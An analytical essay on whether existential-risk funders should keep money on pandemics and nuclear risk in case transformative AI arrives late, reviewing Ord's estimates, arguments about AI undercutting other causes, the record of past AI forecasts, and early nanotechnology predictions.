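# Hedging work on existential risks against long or mistaken AI timelines

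## What it means to hedge against being wrong about AI timelines

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who surveyed the field in *The Precipice* (2020), counts pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI among the biggest. Many people who work on these risks expect transformative AI within a few years. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of science, or by being able to take over if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, quotes this forecast and then argues for a much wider spread of dates. Some people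 conclude from such forecasts that work on pandemics or nuclear weapons has lost most of its value. Others reply that the forecasts may be wrong, and that part of the effort should stay on work that would be useful in that case.

A funder might have a fixed budget to divide between AI risk and non-AI risks. Non-AI risks are existential risks whose main source is not an AI system, even if AI makes them worse, so a pandemic that a terrorist started with a chatbot's help still counts as one. The funder does not know when transformative AI will arrive, but has an AI timeline, a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. This timeline might give transformative AI a 70% chance of arriving before 2040. The other 30% covers the late worlds, the possible futures in which it arrives after a stated date (here 2040) or never. The funder's projects, judged together,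 form a portfolio, and a hedge is work that will be useful if the main expectation proves wrong.

The direction of a hedge therefore depends on what one expects. Ord told Robert Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that governments should hedge against AI that comes early, since most of them plan as if it will not. A funder who expects early AI has to hedge against AI that comes late. A first-year student commenting on the forum post *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040, chose to prepare for late arrival, and suggested call options on the chipmaker Nvidia as a hedge against early arrival.

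The funder needs to consider both the probability of each timeline and its leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if that timeline turns out to be the true one. A timeline with a 30% probability can deserve more than 30% of the money if spending does more good under it than under the others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses the term "leverage" for spending meant to make AI go better, but it also applies to a pandemic budget.

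### How large the risks are

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These are his own judgements, meant to show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning not to treat them as precise or completely objective.

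The AI figure has a structure that matters for hedging. As Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain, Ord multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if such AI arrives. In the half of futures where it has not arrived by 2120, AI adds nothing to the total, and engineered pandemics become the largest of the three risks. In the other half, AI is about six times as dangerous as pandemics. (This assumes that pandemic risk is the same in both halves, which Ord does not say and which is probably false.)

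The nuclear figure depends heavily on the definition of "existential". A war from which humanity recovers, even after thousands of years, does not count. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war of any kind over the century at about 5%, fifty times the existential figure. Shulman and Thornley, who expect such a war to kill billions, put it near 3%. So a funder who wants to prevent billions of deaths will rank risks very differently from one who counts only the permanent loss of the future.

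Ord has since described how the risks have changed but has not revised the numerical estimates. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given in February 2024, Ord said that nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last arms-control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to lapse two years later. Ord saw mixed changes in pandemic risk, since spending on defence after Covid-19 was weak but vaccines were ready within a year, compared with a previous record of ten. The changes in AI risk were also mixed. Ord gave no new figures because the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and no risk had changed by that much. In the November 2025 podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative now", but granted that bright people in the field still think it overblown.

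Other people's lists of risks differ from Ord's. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) describes a Lancet study that singles out malicious use of AI and nuclear war as dangers for this century and rates both as unlikely. The study's pair does not list engineered pandemics separately, though Ord puts their risk at about thirty times that of nuclear war. Past frequencies can't settle the matter, because human extinction would take events that have happened very rarely or never. For this reason, ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* describes all such estimates as deeply uncertain. A funder can use Ord's numbers to see roughly what is at stake, but they are too uncertain to justify a budget split to the nearest ten per cent.

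### Three ways AI might undercut other work

In July 2025, Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined the claim that the approach of AI makes work on other causes useless, or nearly so. They had been hearing this from potential funders and from people who worked outside AI, and they found three arguments for it.

One argument is that aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people want of it, will solve the other problems better than people can. Clatterbuck and her co-author ask how it would do this. Intelligence helps with invention, but solutions also have to get through manufacturing, law and politics. HIV drugs are superb, yet the paper cites an estimate that political failure to deliver treatment will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. Clatterbuck and her co-author also ask whether people who want to cause harm will have AI too.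 No group wants malaria parasites to become drug-resistant, but some people might want a worse pathogen. And if AI will solve everything, it will presumably solve AI safety too, so the same reasoning would make much present AI work pointless.

Clatterbuck and her co-author's longest example is factory farming, so applying their argument to existential risk means extending it. AI seems fairly unlikely to make work on arms control redundant, because the obstacle is what rival governments will agree to. It seems much more likely to do so for vaccine research, since they are most confident in AI's ability to invent things. A funder who expects aligned AI by 2030 therefore has some reason to doubt a laboratory programme that would deliver in 2035.

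The opposite argument is that misaligned AI will kill everyone, or do something comparably final, and so make all other work moot. If *p* is the probability of such an outcome before a project's benefits arrive, and *V* is the project's value otherwise, its expected value is (1 − *p*)*V*. The project keeps nine tenths of its value at *p* = 10%, half at 50%, and a tenth at 90%. Only someone nearly certain of such an outcome can call the work worthless on this ground. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who personally puts the probability that AI will kill all humans above 10%. Harford complains that people make such numbers up, but even a made-up 10% removes only a tenth of the value of pandemic work. Clatterbuck and her co-author add that a nuclear war would also make most other work moot, yet hardly anyone proposes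 dropping everything else to prevent one.

The remaining argument is that AI will change the world so much that present plans will be obsolete, so it is better to save money and wait. Clatterbuck and her co-author answer that one can always learn more by waiting. They add that if AI is as likely to help a plan as to hurt it, the plan may still be the best bet, and that a field that stops work loses its experts in the meantime. The same uncertainty also applies to AI projects. Some of this is right, but it is a strong assumption that AI is as likely to help as to hurt, and one can often make a better estimate for a particular grant. For example, a commenter on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* reasoned that AI probably makes nuclear conflict and engineered pandemics more likely, so work on them remains about as important, but money within those fields should move from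 slow projects, such as wide adoption of germ-killing ultraviolet light, to quick ones, such as early warning of outbreaks.

In all three arguments, the whole value of the future depends on a single event, the arrival of AI. Clatterbuck and her co-author think it may be more like a long series of events, uneven across places and industries. They cite Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that, barring something quite unforeseeable, the century would end with humanity extinct, reduced to barbarism or under a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons continued to matter. One failed prediction proves little about AI, but it is a reason to be wary of planning for only two outcomes.

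### Undercut or merely outweighed

In the comments on the post, a reader objected that all this missed the main point. AI *undercuts* a project if the project achieves less because AI is coming, and *outweighs* it if the project achieves just as much but the same money would achieve more if spent on AI. The reader agreed that plenty of other work keeps its value, but thought AI was so important that money spent on it would nearly always achieve more.

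Clatterbuck replied that she doubted this held in general, and that the choice also depends on what other funders are doing and what a person is good at. She gave an example of AI making other work more valuable. Making the ingredients of biological weapons harder to buy is a good bet but not a great one while attackers lack the knowledge to use them. If AI supplies that knowledge, stopping attackers depends on restricting the ingredients. Another reader suggested as a compromise that AI might cut the value of other causes by 50 to 90%. Clatterbuck did not want to replace one blanket rule with another, since the effect varies by project and AI sometimes makes a project more valuable.

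The objector is right on the narrow point that a funder with one budget can have reason to stop paying for pandemic work simply because AI work is better, even if pandemic work is still useful. Clatterbuck and her co-author had set aside the comparison between the two as too large for one post, so their replies don't settle it, even if they all succeed.

Doubt about timelines also weakens the argument that AI risk outweighs other risks less than one might hope. Transformative AI may be just as dangerous if it arrives in 2060 as in 2030, and Ord's 1 in 10 estimate already includes arrivals as late as 2120. Someone could accept every doubt about short timelines and still spend the whole budget on AI. Late arrival supports moving money to non-AI risks only if it makes today's AI work less valuable, because the work goes out of date or others could do it nearer the time, or if it gives the other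 risks longer to do their damage.

### The argument for a hedge

With those gaps in view, the case for keeping some money on non-AI risks rests on four premises.

1. The timeline may be wrong: transformative AI may well come much later than the funder expects, or never. The sections on past AI forecasts, on nanotechnology and on the probability of late arrival test this.
2. Other existential risks persist in late worlds. Some of them are state risks, which accumulate with every year spent in a dangerous condition, as with nuclear arsenals on alert. The section on a pause, a ban or a stall in AI development asks what such worlds would be like.
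3. Work done now lowers those risks in late worlds. The section on work that pays off whether AI comes early or late looks for the best candidates.
4. That work cannot all be done later, once it has become clear that AI is late. Two sections bear on this: one asks whether work for long timelines can wait, and the other follows fields that lost their funding. The worry there is hysteresis, a lasting loss after a temporary cut, because restoring the money does not at once restore the capacity.

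If the premises hold, delaying non-AI work would lose some value. But the premises do not establish how much money that work should get, or whether AI work still outweighs it. The two sections on dividing a budget address these questions. One uses a single expected-value calculation, and the other uses worldview diversification, which gives separate budgets to different sets of basic assumptions instead of ranking all projects together. Another section compares the argument with how funders currently divide their money, and the last section assesses how well supported the premises are.

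### Why a donor is not an investor

The word "hedge" comes from finance, and it brings along a reason that does not fit. Take the funder who gives 70% to transformative AI before 2040, and suppose, with invented numbers, that the budget does the following amounts of good:

| Where the money goes | AI before 2040 (70%) | AI later or never (30%) | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to AI risk | 10 | 1 | 7.3 |
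| Half to each | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| All to non-AI risks | 1 | 12 | 4.3 |

If the numbers were an investor's wealth, the even split would be attractive. Losing most of one's money hurts more than a large gain pleases, so investors will accept a lower average return to reduce variance, the spread of possible results around the average. An investor whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth would value the all-AI row the same as a guaranteed 5.0, and the even split the same as a guaranteed return of about 5.8.

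Now suppose the numbers are lives saved, so the tenth matters as much as the first. A donor who wants the most expected good should put everything into AI risk, which saves 7.3 lives in expectation, and accept a 30% chance that the money does almost nothing. Splitting the budget gives a steadier result but saves only 5.8 lives in expectation, 1.5 fewer. Doubt about the timeline still matters, because the whole budget should go to AI risk if the probability of late arrival is below 45% and to the other risks if it is above 45%. The donor would divide the budget only if each further unit of money spent on a problem achieved less than the one before.

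In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists choosing the plan that minimises regret over the one with the greatest impact as a common mistake. A donor may still be averse to risk on ethical grounds, and want a good chance of having helped somebody. But that preference would justify more than hedging. As Clatterbuck and her co-author observe, people who dislike a high chance of achieving nothing have less reason to fund existential risk work at all. They would fund bed nets and vaccinations before pandemic defence.

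A community of funders has a reason to spread its work across timelines, even though no single member does. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord advised people to specialise, some in work for early AI and some in work for late AI, so that the community's portfolio covers both. A funder who follows this advice may still put all its money into one of the two, after finding out what the others fund.

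## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

The argument for a hedge starts from the premise that the expected date of transformative AI may be wrong. Many people readily accept this because researchers predicted human-level AI decades ago and it did not come. Those early predictions are weaker evidence than they look that today's forecasts are also too optimistic, and many forecasts from the past few years underestimated the speed of progress. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) examines the common conclusion that AI is prone to hype and that today's forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic as well. A funder who agrees with that conclusion should move any AI timeline later before dividing the budget.

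### The founders' predictions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected in 1967 that most of the problem of creating AI would be solved within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates passed without anything close to human-level AI.

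Muehlhauser checked the original texts and found some of them less extreme than their reputation. In his 1960 text, Simon also wrote that people would keep their greatest advantage in face-to-face services, work in rough surroundings and some kinds of problem solving, so he may not have been predicting human-level AI. The most extreme quotation, from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, has Minsky predicting that machines would match an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the reporter got other basic facts wrong, including Alan Turing's first name.

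Other computer scientists were more cautious than the founders. In a 1972 survey of 67 of them, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. No such computer existed by 2022, so the roughly three fifths who expected one within 50 years were too early.

The founders' mistake also seems to have been a single episode. Muehlhauser dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973 and finds that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which did narrow commercial jobs such as configuring orders for computers. The early optimists were a small group with shared assumptions, including that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Their failure is evidence that able people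 can misjudge AI badly, but it is closer to one failed forecast than to dozens.

### Whether AI is always twenty years away

People have long joked that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had similar time horizons. Armstrong and Sotala also rejected the theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

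They concluded that experts had predicted no better than non-experts, and that recent predictions probably contained the same errors as the failed ones. Both conclusions have since become doubtful.

The comparison with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was reached, in which "expert authority" was one of eight options. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding between the co-authors. Armstrong then sorted the predictors by occupation. Among people working specifically on general AI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27%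 among other AI researchers, who were also much more likely to name a date over 75 years away. The data are sparse, but they suggest that people trying to build general AI expect it sooner than the rest of the field does.

The comparison with failed predictions has a subtler flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies as selection bias. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 people split evenly between predicting AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all three groups from 1980 have failed, along with the ten- and twenty-year groups from 1990 and the ten-year group from 2000. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, though only a third of all predictions were. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter horizons than the whole collection. Armstrong and Sotala found that the two sets look the same, which implies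 that newer predictions differ from older ones, nearly the opposite of what they inferred.

AI Impacts also found that predictions made before and after 2000 had very similar horizons, though the six made before 1980 were all more optimistic than the typical prediction. Similar horizons decade after decade can be a sign that people are ignoring the evidence and naming a conveniently distant date, but they can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, if it has not arrived already, will always see even odds of it arriving within the next twenty years.

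Using old predictions to show that people expect AI too soon has a further problem. A prediction of human-level AI by 1980 failed in 1980, but nobody can show that a prediction of 2080 is too late until the AI arrives. Until then, every prediction known to have failed will be one that was too early, even if most predictions are in fact too late.

Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument does not depend on the spreadsheet. People become good at judgements that they make often and whose results they soon learn, and nobody gets that practice at forecasting the first human-level AI. Experts' dates also commonly differed by fifty years or more, so most of them had to be far off. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that one should be much less certain about any AI timeline, but they did not say that one should move the date later.

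### Surveys of AI researchers

Better evidence comes from asking many researchers the same questions every few years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports surveys of people who had published at leading AI venues. They were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. By the summer of 2022 the date had moved one year earlier, to 2060. By October 2023, about fifteen months later, it had moved another thirteen years, to 2047. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between those last two surveys.

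These dates are uncertain, partly because they depend on how the question was worded. Half of the respondents were asked for the year in which a given probability would be reached, and the other half for the probability by a given year. In 2023 the even-odds date was 17 years away with one wording and 34 with the other. Respondents who were asked about the automation of all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, which should come to nearly the same thing, put even odds at 2116. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that analysts must use judgement both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves. The shift toward earlier dates between the 2022 and 2023 surveys still looks genuine, since even the 34 years was shorter than the 37 years from both wordings combined in 2022.

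Until then the surveys gave no clear sign that researchers were too cautious. For 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and the later surveys, researchers had moved their forecasts to later dates. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 answers after ChatGPT came out, when AI could write a high-school essay but not fold laundry. It judged the experts' forecasts for 32 milestones to have been about right overall.

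The error was much larger for mathematics. Researchers in the 2023 survey predicted that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand respondents, the median date for the same milestone was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Only 21 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

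A respondent who gave a 50% chance of a solution by 2054, and thought the chance was the same each year, would have given about a 4% chance of one within those 21 months. Few others did much better. Todd, who expected faster AI progress than most people did, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict something like it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

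This is one question among dozens, and it gets attention because the forecast missed by so much. But it bears on Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between progress by grind, which people predict fairly well, and progress by insight, which they do not. Their examples of insight were famous unsolved problems in mathematics. They thought that AI forecasts needed much wider margins if AI depended on insights. Most readers would have taken this as a reason to expect delays, but AI progress in mathematics came earlier than forecast.

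### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Short-term forecasts are easier to score because the questions are precise and the answers come quickly. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, compared the median forecasts with what happened. About half of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and the rest were about risks, revenue and public opinion.

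| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
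| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate, and one of the misses was too optimistic. Revenue was almost double the forecast, while public concern rose far less than expected. The respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during the year, and OpenAI did so. That error matters to funders of pandemic work because the forecasters had not expected AI to give much help to people with only basic training.

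These forecasters were an unusual group. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their accuracy gives little support to those timelines, because respondents who expected such AI after 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions (slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance). A person can foresee rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks measure little of what transformative AI requires. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades and disagrees with shorter forecasts largely over what benchmarks measure.

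Todd scored a later period, the eighteen months to October 2026, and found larger errors. On a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. This was bolder than most of the panel's forecasts, yet models reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents, who followed AI closely, had done better with less evidence, correctly expecting 40% by the end of 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Most forecasters thought AI would take until the end of 2026 to reach three hours on this measure, but it did so in April. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026,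 but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, it is reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker of prominent predictions, is less favorable to company leaders than Todd's assessment. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, it listed four as misses, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. The two assessments are more compatible than they appear, because the tracker counts a prediction that comes true a year late as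 a miss, while Todd treats it as a modest error. The tracker also picks the most prominent claims, which are likely to be the boldest.

Todd's ranking also deserves some caution. It covers a short period of unusually fast progress, and Todd had argued publicly in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. More importantly, errors on different questions can share one cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend of the previous year would continue, and that Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. The fast trend continued, so forecasts made this way would have underestimated progress on many questions. If progress had slowed instead, the same forecasts would have looked too bold.

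Earlier tests did not produce the same ranking. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for a tournament on existential risks, with questions about nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate as well as AI. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. In an earlier prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers, and to a lesser extent the economic indicators, according to an analysis published by the funder Open Philanthropy.

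### *AI 2027* and its authors' revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group with an unusually well-documented record, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group presented this as roughly the most likely course of events, not its median forecast. The two can differ by years. A forecaster might think 2027 more likely than any other year and still put more than half the probability on 2030 or later.

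By December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had published a model with median dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032, both well after the events of the scenario. Three months after the model came out, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these dates up to mid-2028 and mid-2030. New AI models had continued the fast trend on METR's time horizon, and both men now thought the horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he lowered the time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one.

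The group also graded the *AI 2027* scenario by estimating how fast the real world was moving through it. If the scenario places an event 20 months after publication and the world moves at 80% of its pace, the event should come after 25 months. In April the group put the pace at roughly 65%. By August it had raised the estimate to 70–90%, which Todd considers good enough to make *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. It put the largest AI company's annual rate at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

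On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) described an unexpectedly large speed-up in AI progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Their own model, less than three months old, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. They shortened their forecasts again and now all expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

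The size of this surprise is uncertain. METR's estimate of 2 was a judgement, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. With the same 80% share for AI, that range gives a speed-up of between about 1.2 and 2.4 or a little more, and 1.2 would be far less surprising. The change from behind schedule to ahead of it is also partly due to measuring progress by a single indicator instead of an average of many. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusions. Still, critics would expect these forecasters to be too bullish, and the evidence that surprised them pointed to faster progress.

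The revisions suggest that these forecasts are imprecise. Lifland's median moved by about a year and a half between December and April, for a milestone that had been only about six years away. A funder who rebuilt a ten-year programme around each new median would have rebuilt it several times in 2026.

### What a forecaster can be wrong about

Benchmarks, economic effects and the arrival of transformative AI are different things to forecast, and a good record on one does not carry over to the others.

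On benchmarks, forecasters have lately underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, with a few exceptions such as SWE-Bench Verified. They also greatly underestimated the revenue of AI companies. But most expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right. Revenue of $100 billion is about a thousandth of world output, so AI companies can grow several times faster than expected without visibly affecting the economy as a whole. For someone deciding whether pandemic work will still matter in 2040, the slow changes in the wider economy may be as informative as the companies' sales.

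Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive cannot be scored until it does. Surveyed researchers moved their forecast from 2060 to 2047, but nobody yet knows whether 2047 is closer to the truth. Recent surprises are evidence about the arrival date only to the extent that fast progress on benchmarks, or in automating AI research, leads to transformative AI soon afterwards.

The funder from the previous section gives 70% to transformative AI before 2040 and 30% to later or never. If the progress of 2026 was twice as likely in a world where such AI comes before 2040 as in one where it comes later or never, the probability of later or never falls from 30% to about 18%. If it was four times as likely, the probability falls to about 10%. On Erdil's view of benchmarks, the ratio would be close to one and the probability would hardly change. The progress in AI research is harder to dismiss in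 this way than a high score in mathematics, because faster AI research is one of the main routes by which transformative AI might come early.

Past forecasting errors justify a wider spread of dates, but not the same correction to every forecast. Adding ten years to every forecast because Simon and Minsky were wrong would have moved the researchers' 2023 mathematics forecast from 2050 to 2060, further from the truth. Subtracting years because most people underestimated 2026 would be equally hasty, since that lesson comes from one stretch of fast progress. Widening the spread can by itself make late worlds considerably more likely. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a funder gives even odds to transformative AI by 2033 and only 10% to its arriving in 2040 or later. The funder then keeps the same midpoint but widens the spread until the late share is 25%. On a lognormal curve, a standard choice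 for waiting times with a long tail, the chance of arrival before 2029 also rises, from about 3% to about 17%. Greater uncertainty therefore strengthens the case both for work on late worlds and for work that has to be finished within two years.

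## Nanotechnology as an earlier technology the field expected soon

Around 2000, several of the people who later built up the field of AI risk thought that molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of making things by mechanically positioning molecules, would probably threaten humanity before AI did. Some of them expected it by about 2010, but it still has not arrived. These forecasts came from inside the existential-risk community, so a funder who relies on that community's judgement about AI has good reason to ask what went wrong.

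### Assemblers and grey goo

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, set out the idea of nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Its central device is the assembler, a microscopic machine that builds with single molecules. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react when they meet by chance. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, an assembler would hold a molecule against a chosen spot and use physical force to supply any energy the bond needed. By repeating this many times, it could build a complex product with nearly every atom in its intended place. Drexler thought assemblers could make more assemblers, though not everything that could exist.

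Living cells already do something similar. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, is a molecular machine that joins small molecules in an exact order. Drexler saw protein engineering as the first major step towards a more general ability to build molecules. Marvin Minsky, one of the AI founders whose forecasts had been much too early, wrote an admiring foreword to Drexler's book.

The danger came from machines that could copy themselves. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The Foresight Institute, which he founded to prepare for nanotechnology, hosts a paper that quotes the passage. Most people call this scenario grey goo, but Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, prefers "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the whole environment.

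Drexler (2004) complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that fear of runaway machines, or "grey goo", had hampered public debate and diverted attention from strategic competition. He and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines. Phoenix later told Open Philanthropy (2014) that grey goo would serve no practical purpose and would be hard to make.

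Phoenix was more worried about general-purpose factories that could make many products, including more factories. If every factory copied itself daily, one would become about a billion in a month. A country with a lead of a few weeks might be able to outproduce every rival's arsenal, and rivals who saw this coming would have a reason to attack first. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* calls grey goo unlikely but possible, and also discusses the risk of an unstable arms race.

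### How high the risk ranked

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which gave the field much of its vocabulary, listed ways in which humanity might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of probability. It put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. Bostrom (2009) still thought that nanotechnology might produce weapons far more destructive than hydrogen bombs or biological agents. Drexler told Foresight's members in December 2001 that a "nanotechnology boom" was beginning, and asked them for ideas and money to prevent the technology's abuse.

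In July 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at a conference in Oxford for the chance of various disasters before 2100. These were some of the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
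| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The participants thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to cause extinction, and two and a half times as likely to kill a million people. They thought a nanotechnology accident, which would include grey goo, was only a tenth as likely as the weapons to cause extinction.

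The survey was informal. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably also worry about them more than most people do. The answers cover the whole period to 2100, so nobody can call them wrong yet, but forecasts that gave early dates clearly failed.

### Yudkowsky's forecasts

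Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did more than almost anyone to develop the case for AI risk, gave some of the most exact dates. In January 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote on a mailing list that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. He expected researchers to publish their results naively and someone to "reduce the Earth to grey goo". In another message early that year, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of "making it", and expected war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, possibly as early as 2003, and self-improving AI in about 2020. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a partly satirical forum post, quotes this message and infers from it a chance of over 70% that nanotechnology would cause extinction. The message does not support that figure, because it did not divide the danger between causes.

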